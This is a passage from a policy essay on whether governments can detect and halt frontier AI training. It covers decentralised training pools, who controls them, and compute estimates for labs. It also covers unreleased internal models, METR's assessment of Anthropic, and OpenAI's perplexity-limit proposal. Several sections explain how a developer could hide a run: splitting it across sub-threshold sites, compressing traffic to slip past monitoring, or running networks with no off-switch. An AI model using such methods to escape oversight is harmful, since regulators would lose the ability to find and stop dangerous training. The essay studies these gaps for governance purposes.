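Epoch AI's figure is 13 times higher. Only 20 groups could contribute to a round, and the figure would exceed the 16-bit peak of 20 groups with eight B200s each. The lower speed also fits better with Epoch AI's own statement that matching Folding@home would require growing 30-fold. At the lower speed, the reference run would take more than 230 years.

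To finish the training run in 90 days, a network would need about 16,000 groups like Covenant-72B's, or 128,000 B200s in total. At $50 an hour per group, that would cost about $1.7 billion. Training is less efficient with so many copies of the model, which could raise the cost above $10 billion if Epoch AI's extrapolation holds. Each group would also need enough memory for a much larger model. A developer with that much money would do better to rent a cluster.

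Participation is also hard to guarantee. At one stage, Covenant-72B attracted fewer groups than its organisers had planned for, so they changed the training schedule to extend the run.

### What a public pool leaves on record

An open pool has to advertise for participants and give them instructions, so outsiders usually know about a run before it finishes. Templar's *Checkpoint One* gives the start date of the Covenant-72B run as 12 September and announces a downloadable early version of the model. The final model, the tokens used and the main settings are also public.

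Pluralis ran a live dashboard showing the number of machines in its run, the speed of training and the model's error rate. An investigator could follow the run daily without a satellite photograph or a leak. Avraham and colleagues later reported that 330 contributors' machines had taken part over 40 days, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

**Records of work** are more reliable than marketplaces' chip counts. On Templar's network, a program called a validator tested whether a sample of the submitted updates improved the model. To catch people who copied others' updates, it also checked whether each update helped more on the data its sender was supposed to have used than on other data. Someone who claimed chips they didn't have and did no training would have earned little. The method can't show which chips did the work or where they were. The public participant count can also overstate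 how much work went into the model, because an average of 24 groups were submitting updates but the validator accepted only 17 at a time.

**Participants' identities** are much harder to find. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 account numbers and treat this as a minimum, since an account can pass to a new owner. But one person could hold several accounts, so there might be fewer people than accounts. Participants' real names aren't on the blockchain. An investigator with legal powers could try to get them from the exchanges where participants sell their tokens, many of which check customers' identities.

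Internet companies may know more. All of Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, a large American company, and downloaded the others' updates from there. The network was meant to have no central provider, but it relied on one company to carry its training traffic. Cloudflare could have known when each account was active and perhaps who paid for it, even though it supplied no chips for the run.

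**A cloud provider** would have seen far less, because a customer who rented eight B200s for Covenant-72B would have looked like thousands of others. Those eight chips have only about 2% of the computing power at which the November 2026 export rule applies, so a Chinese participant could rent them overseas without reaching the rule's threshold.

**The model itself** may not be available to inspect. In Pluralis's design, each participant holds only part of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) explores a stricter design in which no participant can ever obtain the full set of parameters. An investigator could still put questions to such a model if the network offered it as a service, but would have no complete file to seize or test. For now, an investigator could also ask Pluralis for information, because it runs the program that admits machines to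 the network, collects readings from each of them, and hosts the service that saves the model's progress.

### Who is in charge of a pool

A dispute in April 2026 showed how hard this can be for outsiders to establish. Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after publishing its report. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, had kept effective control of the network while presenting it as decentralised, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people formally approve upgrades to the network. Dare accused Steeves of controlling all three positions in practice, and of cutting off the token payments that rewarded Covenant AI's participants. Steeves denied having the power to stop those payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

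A government that wanted to halt a training run on Bittensor could approach one named person if Dare is right, but would have to persuade or block many more if Steeves is. In either case, Covenant AI had chosen the model, the data and the schedule for Covenant-72B, so it could have answered an investigator's questions about the model.

The project that replaced Templar provides less evidence of how its models are trained. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*, competitors submit finished models, and whoever submits the one with the lowest prediction error receives all the rewards until another model beats it. The public record shows who won and when, but the training takes place elsewhere, so outsiders can no longer estimate the compute by counting rounds. A winner might have used its own cluster, rented one or copied most of the work from the previous winner.

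Steeves said at the launch that the project would train a trillion-parameter model, but the models it has published are smaller. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* presents one with 10 billion parameters. The next has 110 billion, but the description copied by greyAll in *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* says that its parameters were still random and that training hadn't begun. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports that another Bittensor project trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines as a demonstration. Parameter counts don't show how much a model has been trained, so these announcements are hard to assess without the number of training tokens.

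### When one company links its own sites

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose separate meanings for two terms that news reports often use interchangeably. They use "distributed" for training across several distant sites under one coordinator, and "decentralised" for training on chips from a community without a central coordinator. Most of the pools described above fall somewhere between the two, because they have many owners but also an organiser.

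Frontier developers already train models across more than one of their own data centres. Google did so for Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, although neither has said how far apart the sites were. The main reason is that several gigawatts of electricity are difficult to get in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Spreading a run over several counties or states makes that much power easier to get. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

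Spreading such a run across several sites wouldn't hide it, because each site would still be enormous, with permits, substations and cooling equipment. But an investigator who attributed the run to one site would badly underestimate its size. Fast fibre-optic links between a company's sites are therefore worth recording along with the sites.

A developer that wanted to hide could use the same methods with smaller sites. The reference run needs 54,000 H100s to finish in nine months at one site. Splitting it among nine sites that exchange results as in DiLoCo would raise the total to about 83,000, or about 9,200 per site, if the loss of efficiency is as large as Epoch AI's figures suggest. Each site would then be just below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most unconcealed data centres.

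Traffic between the sites might not reveal them either. At INTELLECT-1's pace, training a trillion-parameter model would need about 7 gigabits a second without compression. With Covenant-72B's compression, each site would send less than 0.1 gigabits a second and receive about 0.8, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Nobody has publicly shown that such heavy compression works for a frontier model, but the possibility weakens the case for relying on traffic to detect a training run split across cloud providers.

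This seems a more serious threat than an open pool. It takes nine buildings and one determined owner instead of 16,000 participants, and it needs no public instructions or token payments. The owner would still have to obtain 83,000 advanced chips without being traced. That is about a twelfth of the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain untraced.

### The argument over what governments could lose

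Kryś and colleagues are concerned that if training moved to pools, governments would lose the ability to detect it, because a pool needs no conspicuous building. They are also concerned that governments would lose the ability to shut it down. When a developer releases a model's parameters, most people still need a large cluster to run the model at scale, and a government can order the cluster's owner to stop. In a network with no central point, if some machines disappeared, the rest would reorganise themselves and carry on. Some people who build these networks have acknowledged this "no off-switch" problem, but had no clear solution when Kryś and colleagues wrote.

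In the most pessimistic version of the argument, which Ansari describes, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means. That would require pools to keep growing faster than the frontier, and the runs since 2024 don't clearly show that they are.

Kryś and colleagues also give reasons for doubting that governments will lose control. Low-communication methods change how developers can arrange their chips, but don't reduce the number they need. Large companies can adopt any useful technique that a pool invents, and run it on better hardware. Export controls on chips therefore still matter. No network was fully decentralised in 2025, and the pools of 2026 still had points at which someone could intervene, such as the admission program at Pluralis and the storage accounts at Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues also think pools could reduce the power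 of a few large companies, and let people train models on private data without handing the data over.

Epoch AI expects pooled training to stay behind the frontier, but perhaps not far behind, as chips and training methods improve. If so, rules that rely on watching large data centres would work for the biggest models but not for somewhat smaller ones.

How much that matters depends on what the rules are for. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. For that goal, a method that misses even one such run would be inadequate. Barnett suggests that if pools become capable enough, governments could limit the memory of clusters they don't monitor, lower the size at which monitoring starts, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or assign the search to intelligence agencies.

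All of these measures have weaknesses. A memory limit works against DiLoCo, where each group holds a whole copy of the model, but less well against networks that split the model among many machines. Monitoring smaller clusters would intrude on many more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Barnett accepts that a competent developer might fool the internet providers, and compression makes that easier. Intelligence agencies would have a better chance against a large pool than a small one, since they need only one participant to talk.

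## From known compute to known capability

An investigator who has found a developer's chips still doesn't know how good the developer's models are. The number of chips puts an upper limit on the compute that could have gone into those models, but for the leading laboratories that limit is too high to be much help.

### Where a laboratory's compute goes

Most research compute doesn't go into the models a laboratory releases. Epoch AI worked this out for OpenAI in 2024 from press reports about documents shown to investors, which put OpenAI's spending at $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The research cost had been spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two and doubled the figure, bringing the total for research and development, including training, to $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost a little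 under $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research.

The estimate is rough. Its largest item is GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion, though all three assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The investor documents also included forecasts for the last quarter of the year.

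Denain and Wu add that final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If the experiments achieved 20% utilisation and the final runs 40%, then the final runs' 9.6% of spending would have bought about 18% of the operations.

A developer's compute budget can grow while its next model takes less compute to train. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though it projected that OpenAI's research compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

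The same problem affects estimates for 2026, when OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute. Suppose half of that goes to research and between 5% and 25% of the research money goes to final runs. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, those runs would total between 9 × 10^26 and 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about two to nine reference runs. An observer with this estimate still wouldn't know whether OpenAI had trained one large model or a dozen smaller ones.

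Compute spending that doesn't go to research mostly goes to serving users. OpenAI probably divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, while Epoch AI thinks most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. A laboratory that doubles its chips may be preparing a much larger model or may just have gained a lot of customers.

Better methods can also raise capability without more chips. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score, and the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Someone counting chips would have had little reason to expect it then.

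Developers can also copy from stronger models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute in a year, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company that learns from a stronger model this way can skip many of the experiments the leader paid for, though it is unclear how much this saves. MiniMax put a larger share of its research spending into final training runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company catching up, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

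### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Outsiders usually judge a laboratory by the models they can use, and those may not be its best. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that did noticeably better than the company's other models on many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the normal course of research.

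By November the gap seemed wider. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others to stop training new ones.

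The sources are unnamed, and employees worried about safety may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence for the central claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems.

Compute records are of limited use for finding models that a laboratory uses internally but has not released. Employees who use a model for coding are running inference, so a cloud provider would have trouble distinguishing their work from that of paying customers. The provider might notice a large training run that no release followed, but the run could have failed, produced training data for another model, or produced a model that the laboratory was still testing.

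### What landlords and rivals know

Google, Amazon and SpaceX all rent chips to Anthropic and have their own AI models. Each knows how many chips Anthropic has ordered from it, when they came into use and when Anthropic asked for more. An analyst using satellite images has to estimate those dates from when the data centres' roofs were finished.

Some cloud providers can compare several rivals. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI signed cloud agreements with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Google therefore has records about OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own laboratory. Epoch AI also lists Google among the companies renting compute from SpaceX.

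No cloud provider can see all of a developer's compute, though. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips at two Amazon campuses at the end of 2025, about 42–59% of Epoch's median estimate for all of Anthropic's compute. Amazon would have known this part almost exactly but, like outsiders, would have had to guess at most of the rest.

A cloud company may learn more when it also sells access to a tenant's models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their customers. To plan for that, they need to know roughly how many chips the model requires and how much people use it. An engineer could use the number of chips to guess the model's size. The cloud companies can also test the model as any customer can, but that gives them no advantage over the public once it is on sale.

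In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about the partnerships a year earlier. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, and that the developers had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud services. Some agreements also gave the cloud company rights to be consulted, a degree of control, or exclusivity.

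The staff warned that the partnerships could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about the developers that others couldn't get. A cloud company that invests in a developer may therefore know about its research plans and finances as well as its chip orders. The staff were worried about competition, but this information would also make the cloud companies well-informed sources for anyone investigating frontier training.

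Cloud contracts normally require the provider to keep a customer's information confidential, and may restrict which of the provider's employees can use it. Google's cloud staff could know about a sudden increase in Anthropic's orders without being free to tell DeepMind. Legal disclosure requirements can override a contract, as they did with SpaceX's share-sale filing for the Colossus 1 lease and the FTC's orders for the three partnerships. However, American law forbids the FTC to publish trade secrets, so its reports are unlikely to reveal a tenant's chip count.

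Rivals that have no lease with a developer have to estimate its compute, as OpenAI did in the investor memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate its competitor's compute, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill suggests an even smaller figure, so if the memo is wrong, its estimate may well be too high.

Epoch AI checked the 1.4-gigawatt figure for Anthropic against Amazon's chips. Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If the chips supplied half of Anthropic's power, Anthropic was using 58% of them, a believable share for by far their largest outside customer. Epoch AI still allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, partly because OpenAI might have included cooling in the figure.

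The memo also doesn't say which chips Anthropic used, but raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers Epoch AI's estimate by only 15%. Anyone trying to judge capability has a more serious problem, because they can't tell from a rival's gigawatts what its researchers have learned to do with them.

### Looking at the models themselves

To find out what a model can do, somebody has to test it or ask people who have tested it, whether the developer owns its chips, rents them or borrows them from volunteers.

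Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, usually at release. A card can contain useful information about capability but almost none about compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published exam scores but withheld the model's size, its hardware and its training compute. The developer chooses most of the tests, and a model that stays internal may never get a card.

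Governments can check some of these claims. In late 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published their results. Both companies had agreed to give the institutes access. In 2025 the American institute's successor tested several DeepSeek models. It didn't need the developer's permission because anyone could download the parameters. A closed foreign model would have been much harder to examine before its release. Other government tests, such as the National Security Agency's, are secret.

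Evaluators working inside a laboratory can see the most. The most detailed public example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

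METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI doing research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It could not have reached even a rough version of this finding from satellite photographs or cloud bills.

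Readers can't check much of it, however. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it matters more that outsiders can't interpret it themselves.

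One such disagreement, about why Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, is already public. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when its reasoning models appeared and coding agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic's acceleration might also be an effect of reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR's figures leave some room for this explanation. METR agreed that other factors probably influenced the late 2025 acceleration, and it found an increase of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

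The assessment also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

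### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a single measure that laboratories could use to compare their progress and agree on limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage when it learns from a huge body of text and before most reinforcement learning. Software shows the model a passage it hasn't trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that came next. Then:

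loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI has used its own private code as the test text since GPT-3.5. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

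Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't pass a limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Loss has one clear advantage over compute for an observer, because it stays the same if a laboratory finds a way to get the same pretraining result with half the chips. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss for this reason. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

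Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to using loss as a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

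OpenAI's models are good evidence for the first objection. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI produced the difference after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the later model was far more capable.

Open-weight models provide some support for the third objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly reasoning models improved when the underlying model's perplexity stayed the same. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held at the frontier, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers so directly, because laboratories facing a cap would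 put more effort into methods it didn't restrict.

Losses are also hard to compare between laboratories, because each laboratory measures loss on its own code and they divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokens average four characters and another's five, the same loss of 0.9 per token is 0.225 per character for the first and 0.18 for the second. A shared test text and a per-character score would fix part of this, but somebody would have to keep the text out of every laboratory's training data. Outside evaluators could do that, and Kaplan suggests embedding them in the laboratories. OpenAI's essays don't mention outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

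### What compute adds to direct testing

Loss figures, system cards and METR's assessments all depend on a laboratory's cooperation. Much of the evidence about compute doesn't, and it can arrive before there is a model to test. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, and it estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Someone who knew in May 2024 what that site was for would have had nine months' notice of an unusually large model, but couldn't have known that OpenAI would surpass it within months using less training compute.

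The warning time can be much shorter when a developer takes over chips that are already running, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. There might be no warning of a small specialised model.

Compute is a more dependable guide to which companies a regulator should question. If a company has had 50,000 H100s for a year and hasn't reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations, a regulator has a specific reason to ask what it did with them. The company may have a good answer, such as a large inference business.

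The two kinds of evidence would be more useful together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and proposes that laboratories report this regularly. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its internal risk teams, so that they can verify such figures. An evaluator could then compare a laboratory's account of its training runs with the bills from the companies that rent it compute, and ask about any chips missing from that account.
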